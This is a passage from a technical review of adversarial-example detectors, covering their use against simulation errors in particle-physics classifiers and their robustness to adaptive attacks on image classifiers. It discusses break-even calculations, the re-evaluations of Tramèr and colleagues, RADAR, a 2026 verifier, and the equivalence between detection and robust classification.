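| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 48 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 1.13 |

If there may be no adversarial events, the first row is the safest choice because it reduces sensitivity by less than 2%. The third row is the best of the four at 100 adversarial events, and the fourth is best at 400, where its sensitivity is 1.57 times that of a search without a detector. There is no special reason to use a threshold of 0.5 in any of these cases.

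These calculations assume that physicists know how many adversarial events to expect and count them as background. If the simulation has an unnoticed error, they expect only B. With a B of 100, 48 unexpected events would look like an excess of 4.8 standard deviations, close to the five usually required for a discovery. The detector would leave 4.8 of those events and an expected background of 90, an excess of only 0.5 standard deviations. A detector can therefore prevent a false discovery even when it barely improves the expected sensitivity.

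Physicists allow for unknown errors by assigning the background an uncertainty, σ. The sensitivity then becomes S/√(B + σ²), which Canonero and Cowan show is accurate when S and σ² are both much smaller than B. Suppose the whole uncertainty comes from events that the detector can recognise, so that it shrinks σ to (1 − d)σ. The detector then improves the search if

σ² > B · (ε_b − ε_s²) / ( ε_s² − (1 − d)² )

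With the numbers from the first example, σ has to exceed 6.4 events, or 6.4% of the background. At that point σ² is 41, which isn't much smaller than 100, but Canonero and Cowan's fuller formula gives almost the same answer. For a signal of ten events, it gives a sensitivity of 0.82 without the detector and 0.83 with it.

The result is sensitive to the detection rate. If the detector caught only half of the events behind the uncertainty, σ would have to exceed 8.2. If it caught 20%, the same share of the signal that it rejects, no uncertainty would be large enough. Developers measure detection rates on their own attacks, and the realistic perturbations of Flek and colleagues show that the rate on actual simulation errors could be that low.

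A physicist should also compare the detector with other cuts that lose the same amount of signal, such as a stricter threshold on the classifier itself. If a stricter threshold removed 20% of the signal and half the background, the sensitivity would rise by 13% without a second network. The detector is the better choice only if it removes something that the stricter classifier would keep.

### Clean efficiency on recorded collisions

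Physicists need to know a detector's efficiency on recorded collisions, and simulation alone cannot give it. Bechtle and colleagues estimated this efficiency for the jet-tagging task. They took collisions from the SingleMu dataset, which CMS recorded in 2012, processed them the same way as the simulated events, and passed them through detectors trained only on simulation. They treated every recorded event as clean and measured the share that the detectors let through at a range of thresholds, averaged over all their runs.

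Their detectors return a score for being clean, so a higher threshold is stricter. At 0.8, for example, a detector passes only events it rates at least 80% likely to be clean. Even at thresholds above 0.8, the efficiency on clean events stayed around 0.8. The average efficiency was nearly the same for recorded and simulated events, but it varied more between runs for the recorded events.

This is good evidence that moving from simulation to real data does not make the detectors reject many more events, which was the problem with the jailbreak detectors. If the detectors reject signal and background equally, an efficiency of 0.8 is equivalent to losing 20% of the data. Bechtle and colleagues do not report detection rates at these thresholds, so we can't tell what share of adversarial events the detectors would catch in return for that loss.

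Agreement between recorded and simulated events does not rule out a small number of damaging errors. Suppose a detector flags 20% of clean events and 90% of adversarial ones, and 1% of recorded events are adversarial. It would then flag 20.7% of recorded events, and the 0.7 percentage point difference from the clean rate could easily be smaller than the spread between runs. Yet 1% of 40,000 background events is 400, as many as the classifier accepts in the example search. Recorded events are also not labeled as signal or background, so the test measures the efficiency on the mixture CMS recorded, and the efficiency on signal still has to come from simulation.

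Bechtle and colleagues nevertheless call the loss of clean events negligible. They argue that a detector would have to be very bad at recognising clean inputs to filter out enough training data to harm the classifier.

That argument is convincing about how well the classifier learns. A detector that removed 20% of the jet-tagging training set would leave about 224,000 events, and in a separate experiment the classifier became noticeably worse only when the researchers cut the set to 70,000. But the figure of 0.8 concerns the events that physicists analyse after training. Even if the classifier is as good as before, the search has a fifth fewer events to work with, and only more collisions can make up for that loss, however large the training set.

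### Clean events that detectors reject repeatedly

The average efficiency does not show whether a detector loses clean events at random or keeps losing the same ones. To test this on the jets, Bechtle and colleagues counted how many of ten detectors flagged each clean event.

If every clean event has the same probability p of being flagged in each run, and the runs are independent, then among N events the expected number with exactly k flags is

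E_k = N · (10 choose k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(10−k)

where "10 choose k" is the number of ways to pick k runs out of ten. They estimated p from the average accuracy of the detectors on clean events. To judge whether an observed count O_k was too high, they calculated the probability that a Poisson distribution with mean E_k would give a count of O_k or more. They called an excess significant if this probability was below 5%.

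If each of 10,000 clean events has a 2% chance of being wrongly flagged in each of ten runs, then by chance alone about 8,171 events would never be flagged and 1,667 would be flagged once. The next table continues these counts. Its last column has the same average error rate, but 500 difficult events have a 20% chance of being flagged in each run, while the other 9,500 have a chance of about 1%.

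| Flags in ten runs | Expected by chance | Smallest significant count | Expected with 500 difficult events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 153 | about 175 | 195 |
| 3 | 8 | 14 | 102 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 2 | 44 |

A group of difficult events barely changes the number of events with two flags but greatly increases the numbers with three and four. Even two events with four flags would be significant, because only 0.3 are expected by chance. The test can therefore detect a small group that the average error rate would not reveal.

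The significant excesses on the jets were at two, three and four flags. If events differ only in how likely each detector is to flag them, excesses at all three counts require an average error rate below about 11% or above 44%, and the higher range is implausible for detectors that did much better than chance. With an average of 20%, for example, two flags would be about the most common result, and differences between events would leave fewer events with two flags than chance predicts. The detectors therefore probably let through at least 89% of clean simulated events at the threshold used for this test, compared with 80% at the strictest thresholds.

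The ten detectors are not fully independent, since they share an architecture and learned from the same simulated clean events. Some of the repeated errors may come from gaps in that sample, and would change if physicists generated a new one. Retraining the same network from new starting weights would not remove those errors.

Repeated losses of the same kind of event are more harmful to a measurement than random losses. If a detector rejects 10% of events at random, physicists can divide the count by 0.9 and recover the right rate, with a slightly larger statistical error. If the losses are concentrated in one kind of event, they change the shape of the distribution. Suppose an experiment records 1,000 events at low momentum and 100 at high momentum:

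| | Low momentum | High momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded events | 1,000 | 100 |
| After losing 10% at random | 900 | 90 |
| After losing 5% at low and 60% at high momentum | 950 | 40 |

The detector rejects 110 events in both cases. After the concentrated loss, a physicist who divides both counts by 0.9 would find 44 high-momentum events instead of 100 and might mistake the shortage for a physical effect.

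Measuring the detector's efficiency separately in each region corrects for this, but for signal the measurement relies on the simulation. If the simulated high-momentum efficiency were 0.4 and the true value 0.5, the corrected rate would be 25% too high. The statistical error also grows, from about 11% with 90 events to 16% with 40.

In a search for an unexpected particle, the detector might reject most of the signal. It learns to flag events in regions where simulated clean events are rare and adversarial ones are common, and a new process that nobody simulated could produce events in exactly those regions. Physicists could not correct for this loss, because they would have no simulated events of that process to measure the efficiency with. One precaution is to keep the flagged events and examine them as a separate sample. A cluster there that the simulation does not predict could point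 to an error or a new particle.

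## Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

An oblivious attack looks for a perturbation that changes the classifier's label and stops when it finds one. For most inputs, many perturbations would change the label, so a detector that flags the one it is given may still miss the others. An attacker who knows about the detector can keep searching until a perturbation fools both the classifier and the detector.

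Detectors that do almost perfectly against a standard attack can fail when the attacker also targets them. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) trained detectors with six network architectures on each of three image collections. All 18 had an AUC of 1.00 against PGD. When the attack also targeted the detector, 15 of the 18 had an AUC of 0.00, and the best had 0.61. An AUC of 0.00 means that the detector gave adversarial images lower scores than practically all clean ones. At a threshold that flags 5% of clean images, the attack succeeded on 37% of images against the most resistant detector and on 81–100% against the others.

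### The adaptive test

In 2017 Metzen and colleagues proposed a simple objective for an attack on both networks, a weighted sum of their losses:

(1 − σ) · L_cls(x′) + σ · L_det(x′)

L_cls is the classifier's loss for the true label, so it is large when the classifier gets x′ wrong. L_det is the detector's loss for the label "adversarial", so it is large when the detector misses x′. The attack searches the allowed perturbations for the x′ that maximizes the weighted sum. The weight σ lies between 0 and 1. The attack is oblivious to the detector when σ is 0, but when σ is 1 it ignores the classifier and can succeed trivially by leaving the input unchanged.

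As an evaluation, the test has six steps.

1. State the allowed perturbations, such as changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel value.
2. Fix the detector's threshold at a chosen false positive rate, such as 5%.
3. Run the attack on every test input at several values of σ.
4. Count the attack as successful on an input if, at any σ, the classifier's label is wrong and the detector does not flag the input.
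5. Report the success rate together with the share of clean inputs flagged.
6. Repeat the test with larger perturbations and longer searches.

The last step checks the attack itself. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so a competent attack cannot succeed less often with it. If the success rate falls as the budget grows, the attack is missing perturbations that work, and the detector is weaker than the test suggests.

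A successful attack proves that a detector has a weakness, but a failed attack may only mean that the tester searched badly.

### What happened to the first detectors

Metzen and colleagues ran this attack on their own detector, changing each colour value by at most one step on its 256-step scale. At weights of 0.3 and 0.4, the detector's accuracy fell close to chance, and the classifier labelled fewer than 30% of the images correctly.

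They then trained a second detector against the same kind of attack. They attacked a random half of the images in each training batch, choosing σ at random each time, so the adversarial images changed as the detector learned. They worried that training might oscillate as the detector and the attack adapted to each other, but it stabilized without careful tuning. This detector's accuracy stayed above 70% at every σ.

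That 70% is the accuracy over clean images and successful adversarial images together, not a detection rate, and the two groups may differ in size. At a σ where half of the attacks succeed, there are two clean images for every adversarial one, so a detector that never flags anything would be 67% accurate.

Later that year, Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detection methods from seven papers and defeated all of them. Five made the classifier no more robust, three made it slightly more robust, and two helped only on simple datasets. When the detector was a neural network, they treated it and the classifier as one network with an extra class for flagged inputs, then searched for the smallest change to an input that produced a chosen wrong label instead of a flag. The attack succeeded every time against the designs of Grosse and Gong.

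The table gives the average size of the change the attack needed, measured as an L2 distance. The last two detectors are by Feinman and colleagues. One checks how close an image's activations are to those of training images with the same label. The other uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the classifier, and flags images on which the output varies too much.

| Detector | Images | Without detector | With detector |
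|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Gong | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Metzen | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Feinman, activations | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Feinman, dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

Metzen's detector increases the change an attacker must make to an image by 34%, but the change is too small to see with or without the detector. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so if the change is spread evenly, it grows from about 0.8 to about 1.0 steps out of 256 per value.

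Dropout did best overall. It raised the required change about fivefold on CIFAR-10, to 1.1, though the change was still invisible. Carlini and Wagner's first attempt made the detector look moderately robust, since it still caught 60% of the adversarial images. But their objective suited the search method poorly, and after they rewrote it, the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

These attacks used the detector's parameters, which a real attacker may not have. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis*, consider the typical attacker unable to see the detector at all. They expect full access only in rare cases, such as a compromised server or a rogue employee.

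An attacker may not need full access, though. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained a detector on each half, and attacked one using only their knowledge of the other. Against Metzen and colleagues' design, 84% of the adversarial images also fooled the second detector. Making the images more strongly adversarial raised this to 98% but increased distortion by 28%. They report these figures for MNIST, although they tested that detector on CIFAR-10 elsewhere. For Grosse's design, the attack succeeded 98% of the time with or without the defence, and the average distortion rose only from 5.1 to 5.3. Keeping the detector's parameters secret therefore offers little protection if the attacker knows the design and has similar data. A system that visibly refuses flagged inputs also reveals some information about its detector with each refusal.

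### Asymmetrical adversarial training

The obvious remedy is to train the detector on attacks designed to evade it, as Metzen and colleagues did. *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* (Yin, Rohde and Kolouri, 2019) developed this into a more principled method with one detector for each class.

A ten-class problem uses ten detectors, one trained for each class. When the classifier labels an image "cat", only the cat detector examines it, which has to distinguish real cats from images of other things altered to pass as cats. This is a narrower task than recognising every kind of adversarial image.

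Let d_k be the output of the detector for class k, where 1 means "flag" and 0 means "let through". (The paper uses the opposite labels.) Let S be the set of allowed perturbations and ℓ the cross-entropy loss. Training looks for the detector weights that minimise

average over x outside class k of [ max over δ in S of ℓ( d_k(x + δ), 1 ) ] + average over clean x in class k of ℓ( d_k(x), 0 )

The first term perturbs an image of another class, such as a dog, to make the cat detector as likely as possible to accept it as clean. Training then adjusts the weights so that the detector flags even this image. The second term keeps the detector from flagging real cat images. The method is asymmetrical because it perturbs only images from outside the class.

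A real attacker has to satisfy one more condition, which is that the classifier must label the perturbed dog "cat". Otherwise the cat detector never sees it. The exact training problem would therefore allow only perturbations with f(x + δ) = k, where f is the classifier, and this condition is awkward to enforce during a search. Yin and colleagues drop it. Removing a condition gives the maximum more perturbations to choose from, so the maximum can only stay the same or rise:

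max over δ in S with f(x + δ) = k ≤ max over δ in S

Suppose three perturbations of an image give the detector losses of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.4, and only the first two make the classifier output "cat". The detector only has to handle those two, so its worst relevant loss is 0.9, but training uses 1.4. A detector that does well on this harder problem does at least as well on the real one. Training also no longer needs the classifier, because the attack targets only the detector. However, the detector must also resist perturbations that would never reach it because the classifier doesn't label them "cat". This uses up some of its capacity and may make it reject more clean images.

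As further simplifications, the derivation assumes that the budget is large enough to push any image into any class, and it sorts the training images by their true labels instead of the classifier's labels. The second simplification is reasonable because a classifier usually fits its training images almost perfectly.

Yin and colleagues describe the result as a performance guarantee for limited perturbations. The inequality is exact, but the guarantee also requires finding the true maximum for every image, and they approximate it with PGD. In one of their experiments, the training attack was too coarse to find the most damaging perturbations. Its steps were half as large as the whole perturbation budget. The resulting detector had an AUC of 0.9965 against an attack with moderately smaller steps, but 0.8848 against one with more and much finer steps. A detector trained with smaller steps scored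 0.9866 and 0.9892 on the same two tests.

With suitable steps, the detectors held up well against longer searches. Extending the attack from 40 steps to 500 lowered the AUC by less than 0.01 for the two detectors tested this way. On MNIST, the detectors' AUCs were at least 0.994 for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the AUC ranged from 0.79 for the weakest class to 0.96 for the strongest.

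Yin and colleagues also measured how much an attacker had to change an image to get past the system when it flagged 5% of clean images. On MNIST the average L2 distance was 5.65, against 3.68 for the dropout detector, the best in Carlini and Wagner's tests. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.5, against 1.1. These distances are rough because the researchers had difficulty finding the smallest successful change for each image. For CIFAR-10, they chose the versions of the detectors that did best on the test images, so they do not claim that the results carry over to new images.

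The method uses ten detectors, each the size of the classifier, which made the system about ten times slower on CIFAR-10. Training took an estimated 2.7 times as long as ordinary adversarial training, and longer with large batches. Training against larger perturbations also made performance worse on clean images. For one of the detectors, the AUC for telling its own class from unperturbed images of other classes stayed at about 0.998 after training with a perturbation budget of 2/255, but fell from 0.997 to 0.991 with a budget of 8/255.

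### The 2020 re-evaluation

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, reported that the share of new defences published with an adaptive test rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then tested thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, including several detectors, and showed that every one was weaker than its published test had indicated.

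Asymmetrical adversarial training was the one defense that Tramèr and colleagues initially expected to resist their attacks. Its design was simple and its original tests were sensible, but they found a flaw in the objective of the adaptive attack used in those tests. Once the classifier's label was wrong, the attack tried to raise the clean score of whichever wrong class's detector scored highest. Only the detector for the label that the classifier gives affects the outcome, so the attack could use its limited budget to fool a detector that would not be applied to the image. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong class at a time, attacking both the classifier and the matching detector, and kept the best result.

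All figures are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%. Robust accuracy here means the share of images on which the attack fails. The second version in the table has no separate classifier. It gives each image the label of the detector with the highest clean score, and rejects the image if even that score is low.

| Version | Original test | Re-evaluation |
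|---|---|---|
| Classifier plus ten detectors | 30% | 11% |
| Ten detectors alone | 55% | 37% |

The second version kept more of its robustness, but its 37% was still lower than the figure for a single classifier with ordinary adversarial training. Doubling the length of the attack and restarting it ten times lowered the figures by only one percentage point. Tramèr and colleagues think a much stronger attack is unlikely, since the system is simple and shows no sign of blocking the attack's search.

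They also suggest that the weakness remains because the training teaches the wrong classes' detectors to reject a perturbed image but never teaches the true class's detector to accept one. Training all the detectors on every perturbed image might do better.

An ordinary programming choice distorted the test of another of the thirteen, a detector that flags images whose label is either too easy or too hard to change. In the original evaluation, PGD succeeded on 8.5% of images with the usual cross-entropy loss and on more than 32% with a different loss. Tramèr and colleagues found this gap suspicious because the two losses usually give results within a few percentage points of each other. They found that the attack in the published code left out the step that gives every gradient the same scale, so the cross-entropy attack barely changed the images.

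They advise keeping the attack simple and choosing an objective that rises only when the attack gets closer to success. They also conclude that nobody can automate the adaptive test, since each of the thirteen defences needed its own adjustments, so it matters who runs the test. Outsiders cut the robust accuracy of asymmetrical adversarial training by about two thirds in one version and one third in the other, even though its designers had tested it in good faith and more carefully than most.

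### Hardened detectors since then

Lapid and colleagues' method, RADAR, first trains a detector on PGD images, as usual, and then continues training it on images that attack the classifier and the detector together, generating new ones for every batch. The attack targets whichever network it has not yet fooled, rather than using a fixed σ, and is designed to preserve its progress against the other.

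After this training, the 18 detectors that initially did badly had AUCs between 0.94 and 1.00 against the adaptive attacks. With a budget of 16/255 and a threshold that flags 5% of clean images, the attacks succeeded on at most 6% of images, and for most detectors they never succeeded. At 8/255, Lapid and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 99.8%. That is far above the 11% and 37% for the ten-detector systems in the re-evaluation, so the tests behind it need a close look.

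When Lapid and colleagues reduced the size of the perturbations, their attacks succeeded more often, on up to 17% of images. Every small perturbation also fits within the larger budget of 16/255, so the true success rate against that detector at 16/255 must be at least 17%. The attack at the larger budget therefore missed perturbations that would have succeeded.

The step size may be part of the explanation. Lapid and colleagues used steps of 0.03, about half of the 16/255 budget. When Yin and colleagues used steps of half the budget, they got a detector that looked robust but was not. Lapid and colleagues also found that the attack's loss stopped improving after a few steps against the hardened detectors, and took this as a sign of resilience. It could equally mean the search got stuck. An attack with much finer steps, or one that starts from the successful small perturbations, would help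 tell the two apart.

RADAR's detector rejects 5% of clean images at the threshold Lapid and colleagues use. They overlook these rejections when they say that RADAR involves no trade-off with clean accuracy because it does not change the classifier. The journal version of *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) explains that they disregard the classifier's prediction whenever the detector flags an image. If that means leaving the image out of the accuracy calculation, the reported accuracy could stay the same even if the detector rejected a fifth of all clean images.

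The most recent hardened detector, from November 2026, has more modest results and a more careful evaluation. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses a second classifier, the verifier, as the detector. The verifier starts as a copy of the first classifier and is then trained to correctly label images that fool the first classifier and also challenge the verifier. The system flags an image when the verifier's probability for the label the first classifier chose falls below a threshold. Each label has its own threshold, set so that the system flags about 5% of the clean images that receive that label.

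Training also uses "signatures", records of the internal activations typical of each class. These help generate adversarial images that resemble the target class in their internal activations as well as in the network's output. The system does not need the signatures after training.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran the adaptive tests themselves, using 1,000 successful adversarial images per test. They repeated everything with three random starting points, and the table gives the averages. Attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 in the L∞ columns, and the whole image by an L2 distance of at most 3.0 in the last column. Detection rates are at a 5% false positive rate unless stated otherwise.

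| Images | Clean images flagged in use | Caught, L∞ | Caught, L∞, at 1% false positives | Caught, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6% | 39% | 22% | 3% |
| SVHN | 5.1% | 42% | 25% | 2% |
| STL-10 | 5.3% | 47% | 29% | 62% |

The verifier misses more than half of the adversarial images even under the kind of attack it trained on. The four simpler detectors that Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked in the same way did much worse, missing 97–100%. Two other L∞ attacks not used in training gave almost the same results, but all three attacks search within the same budget, so this is weak evidence that the results generalize.

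The L2 results differ sharply between datasets, and image size may explain much of this. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 or SVHN image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.7, so a budget of 3.0 allows larger changes than any the verifier trained on. STL-10 images are 96 pixels wide instead of 32. At full resolution, the same change to every value gives an L2 distance of 5.2, so a budget of 3.0 is fairly small.

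In experiments that removed one component at a time, the verifier's AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.817 to 0.010 when it was trained without adversarial images aimed at it. Removing the signatures raised the AUC against PGD from 0.791 to 0.832 but lowered the verifier's accuracy on clean images. The robustness therefore comes from adaptive training, while the signatures reduce it somewhat and improve accuracy on clean images.

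| Hardened detector | Budget | Clean inputs flagged | Result of adaptive test | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metzen and colleagues | 1/255 | Not reported | Accuracy above 70% | Its designers |
| Yin and colleagues, with classifier | 8/255 | 5% | Attack fails on 30% of images | Its designers |
| The same | 8/255 | 5% | Attack fails on 11% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| RADAR | 16/255 | 5% | Attack fails on 94–100% | Its designers |
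| Verifier | 8/255 | About 5% | Catches 39–47% of successful attacks | Its designers |

The rows are not directly comparable. The share of images on which an attack fails includes those the classifier still labels correctly, while the verifier's detection rate covers only images that fooled the classifier.

### Whether such an attacker matters in physics

No one at CERN is trying to get background events past a detector. Simulation errors do not depend on the classifier, so Bechtle and colleagues tested their detectors on events made with other classifiers. These errors do not depend on the detector either, which is a good reason not to use the adaptive test to predict what physicists will encounter.

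But it does not make their figures a worst case, because none of their tests targeted the detector. The corrected fooling ratio of 0.05 to 0.08 in the ten-run test is for events from an attack that was free to leave any trace a detector could learn, as long as the histograms and pairwise correlations stayed close to the originals. An error can lack those traces by chance. The perturbations that Flek and colleagues limited to measurement error were not aimed at a detector either, and no detector could find them.

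Physicists could also create the effect of an adaptive attacker without meaning to, by repeatedly using the detector to find flaws in a simulation and then fixing them. After several rounds, the remaining errors would be the ones the detector does not recognise. It would detect them at a much lower rate than it detected the original adversarial events. The same thing already happens with the standard comparisons of histograms and correlations.

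The difference could determine whether a detector is worth using. The detector in the earlier break-even example caught 90% of adversarial events and broke even once about 48 of them reached the signal region. If it caught only 40%, roughly the verifier's rate under adaptive attack, it would break even at 650.

The adaptive test could be applied to physics with few changes. CONSERVAttack chooses the direction of each change from the classifier's loss alone. The weighted sum of Metzen and colleagues could replace that loss, while the caps on the histograms and correlations stayed the same. The corrected fooling ratio at each σ would then show how often the attack can fool both networks within those caps. If the ratio stayed near 0.05, that would be fairly strong evidence that harmful errors of this kind are detectable, provided that the attack passed the checks on its strength. If it rose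 to 0.4 or more, the published figure would hold only for errors that resemble the oblivious attack.

Hardening a physics detector in response would probably lose signal, since the adversarial events that are hardest to catch lie among signal events, as in the donut experiment. The image papers measure the loss over all clean images, and most fix it at 5%. If a search lost 5% of its accepted signal, the detector would have to catch more than about 10% of the adversarial events to improve the expected sensitivity. The verifier caught far more than 10% of the L∞ attacks, but when the attack changed it caught fewer than 10% on two of the three datasets.

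## Checking a claimed result against the limits of robust classification

Adaptive tests take skill and time, and a failed attack proves little. A reader who cannot run one can still check whether a published detection result is believable. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) shows how to turn a detector that withstands every perturbation up to a distance ε into a classifier that withstands every perturbation up to ε/2, and how to do the reverse. Both constructions need an impractical amount of computation, but they connect detection to robust classification, where researchers have tested results far more thoroughly. A detection result that implies a classifier much more robust than any known one is probably wrong.

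### Robust risk with detection

The theorem treats the classifier and detector as one system, f, which returns either a label or a flag. For an input x with true label y, the system fails in two situations:

- It mislabels or flags the clean input.
- Some perturbed input x̂ within distance ε of x gets a wrong label and no flag.

The share of inputs on which the system fails is its robust risk with detection:

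R(ε) = average over (x, y) of [ max over x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε of 1( f(x) ≠ y or f(x̂) is neither y nor a flag ) ]

Here d is the distance measure, and 1(·) equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The robust accuracy with detection is one minus this risk.

Robust accuracy with detection counts a flagged input as an error only if the input is clean. If flagging clean inputs weren't an error, a system that flagged everything would have a perfect score. Suppose a system flags 5 of 100 clean images and mislabels 4 others, and an attacker can cause an undetected misclassification on 20 of the remaining 91. Its robust accuracy with detection is 71%. This measure is stricter than the robust accuracies in the 2020 re-evaluation, which left the 5% of clean images that were rejected out of the score.

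### From a detector to a classifier

The new classifier handles an input x̂, which someone may have perturbed, as follows:

1. Run the detection system on x̂. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it flags x̂, search all points within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system does not flag, and use that point's label.
3. If there is no such point, guess.

Suppose the system is robust at distance ε on a clean input x, and an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to reach x̂. If the system returns a label for x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it flags x̂, the search always finds something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system does not flag it. The search may find a different point, x′, but the triangle inequality gives

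d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so the label of x′ is correct too. The new classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 on every input where the detection system is robust at ε.

The proof uses two balls. The large one has radius ε and is centred on x, and every point in it is either labelled correctly or flagged. The small one has radius ε/2 and is centred on x̂. It lies entirely inside the large ball and contains x, so it has at least one correctly labelled point and no wrongly labelled ones.

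Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, with clean inputs as codewords and perturbations as transmission errors. Suppose a sender transmits the codeword 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". The receiver can detect up to two flipped digits, because two flips cannot turn one codeword into the other, but can correct only one, by choosing the nearer codeword, so 010 becomes 000. In general, a code that detects a given number of errors can correct half as many.

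The search in step 2 makes the classifier impractical. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so trying only the highest and lowest allowed value of each would mean checking 2^3072 images, a number with 925 digits. Gradient methods could search faster, but they are not guaranteed to find an unflagged point.

### From a classifier to a detector

The reverse construction starts with a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The new detector labels x̂ with the classifier, searches within ε/2 of x̂ for a point with a different label, and flags x̂ if it finds one.

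Suppose the classifier is robust to changes of up to ε/2 on x, and an attacker moves x by at most ε to a point x̂ with a wrong label. The midpoint between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier labels it correctly. The search around x̂ then finds a point with a different label, and the detector flags x̂. The paper states this result for any distance measure, but the proof needs a midpoint, which may not exist if distances come in whole steps. For example, if two images differ in three pixels, no image is within 1.5 pixel changes of both.

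The classifier built from a detector is at least as accurate on clean inputs as the detection system, because it copies every label the system gives. The detector built from a classifier, however, flags every clean input that has a differently labelled point within ε/2. The strongest CIFAR-10 classifier in the 2026 records discussed below labels 93.6% of clean images correctly, but only 75.28% under attacks of 8/255. The detector built from it would have a robust accuracy of about 75% at 16/255, but it would also flag at least 18% of clean images even though the classifier labels them correctly.

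### Why an impractical classifier is still informative

The theorem is a useful check only if unlimited computing power doesn't make robust classification easy. Nobody has proved this, but Tramèr argues that the main obstacle is a shortage of data. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is in generalising to new ones. The constructions need no extra training data and use their unlimited computation only after training. Later work on scale also suggests that robust classification is hard. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated that existing methods would need about 10^30 operations to match people on CIFAR-10, even with unlimited data. That would take 25,000 high-end GPUs roughly 3,000 years.

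The theorem also carries over limits that hold for every classifier, however slow. Earlier work had shown that on some tasks any classifier with high clean accuracy must have low robust accuracy at a certain distance. By the theorem, any accurate detection system for those tasks must do equally badly at twice that distance. (The paper says half the distance, which appears to be a slip.)

### The calculation

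Most papers on detectors do not report robust risk with detection, but a reader can estimate it from more common figures.

1. Find the largest perturbation the test allowed, ε, and how the paper measured it.
2. Take the false positive rate and the false negative rate (the share of adversarial inputs missed) at the same threshold.
3. Add the classifier's error rate on clean inputs.
4. Subtract the total from 1 to get the implied robust accuracy.
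5. Compare this with the best robust classifier for the same images at ε/2.

The sum counts some inputs twice, such as a clean image that the classifier mislabels and the detector also flags. The true figure can therefore be higher than the estimate, which makes the check lenient.

Take the detector of Metzen and colleagues as Carlini and Wagner rebuilt it, with a false positive rate of 28% and a false negative rate of 19% against their strong oblivious attack. If the classifier mislabels 8.5% of clean images, the implied robust accuracy is

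1 − (0.28 + 0.19 + 0.085) = 0.445

The attack needed an average L2 change of 0.169, so the detector should be compared with classifiers tested at about half that size, 0.085. The best CIFAR-10 classifier reaches 87.28% robust accuracy even at 0.5, so 44.5% is believable. This check can only rule out implausible results, so passing it is not evidence that the detector is robust. An adaptive attack defeated the detector with an average change of 0.227.

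A detector that Raghuram and colleagues published in 2021 fails the check. They reported that on CIFAR-10 it missed at most 19% of adversarial images with a false positive rate of at most 20%, and that the classifier's error was 5%. These figures imply a robust accuracy of at least 56% for L2 perturbations of up to 4. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached only 10%, at a distance of 2. Raghuram and colleagues had used an adaptive attack, so the most likely explanation is that the attack was too weak. On MNIST they allowed perturbations of up to 8.9, much more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed that much change could often substitute a genuine image of another digit, which no detector could recognise as altered.

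Tramèr left out papers that report only an AUC, for lack of a useful bound. The inequality between the AUC and total variation distance does supply one when the AUC is very high. At the best threshold, the false positive and false negative rates add up to at most

√( 2 · (1 − AUC) )

For an AUC of 0.99 the bound is 0.14, so a system whose classifier has a 5% error rate would have an implied robust accuracy of at least 81%. For an AUC of 0.9 the bound is 0.45, which is too loose to identify most exaggerated results.

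### The survey of 14 detectors

Tramèr applied the calculation to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the results implied a classifier more robust than any known at the time. The margin was small for a few but often very large, as with the 56% against 10% for Raghuram's detector. None of the papers mentioned that its results would be a breakthrough in classification. Most had tested the detector only against fixed attacks but concluded that it was robust in general.

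The two that passed were a detector by Jha and colleagues and the statistical test on noisy copies that Hosseini and colleagues later improved on. Other researchers broke several of the 12 that failed, including Grosse's and Feinman's early detectors and the asymmetrically trained detectors of Yin and colleagues.

### Whether the verdicts stand in 2026

Classifiers have improved since the survey, so some of its comparisons are out of date. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks robust classifiers by their accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, recorded the leading results in July 2026:

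| Images | Perturbation limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All three use the method in *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies an already trained robust classifier to block small variations in its internal features. The newest model on the leaderboard also dates from 2024, so the records did not change in 2025 or the first half of 2026. Earlier progress was modest. The CIFAR-10 record at 8/255 was about 71% in 2023.

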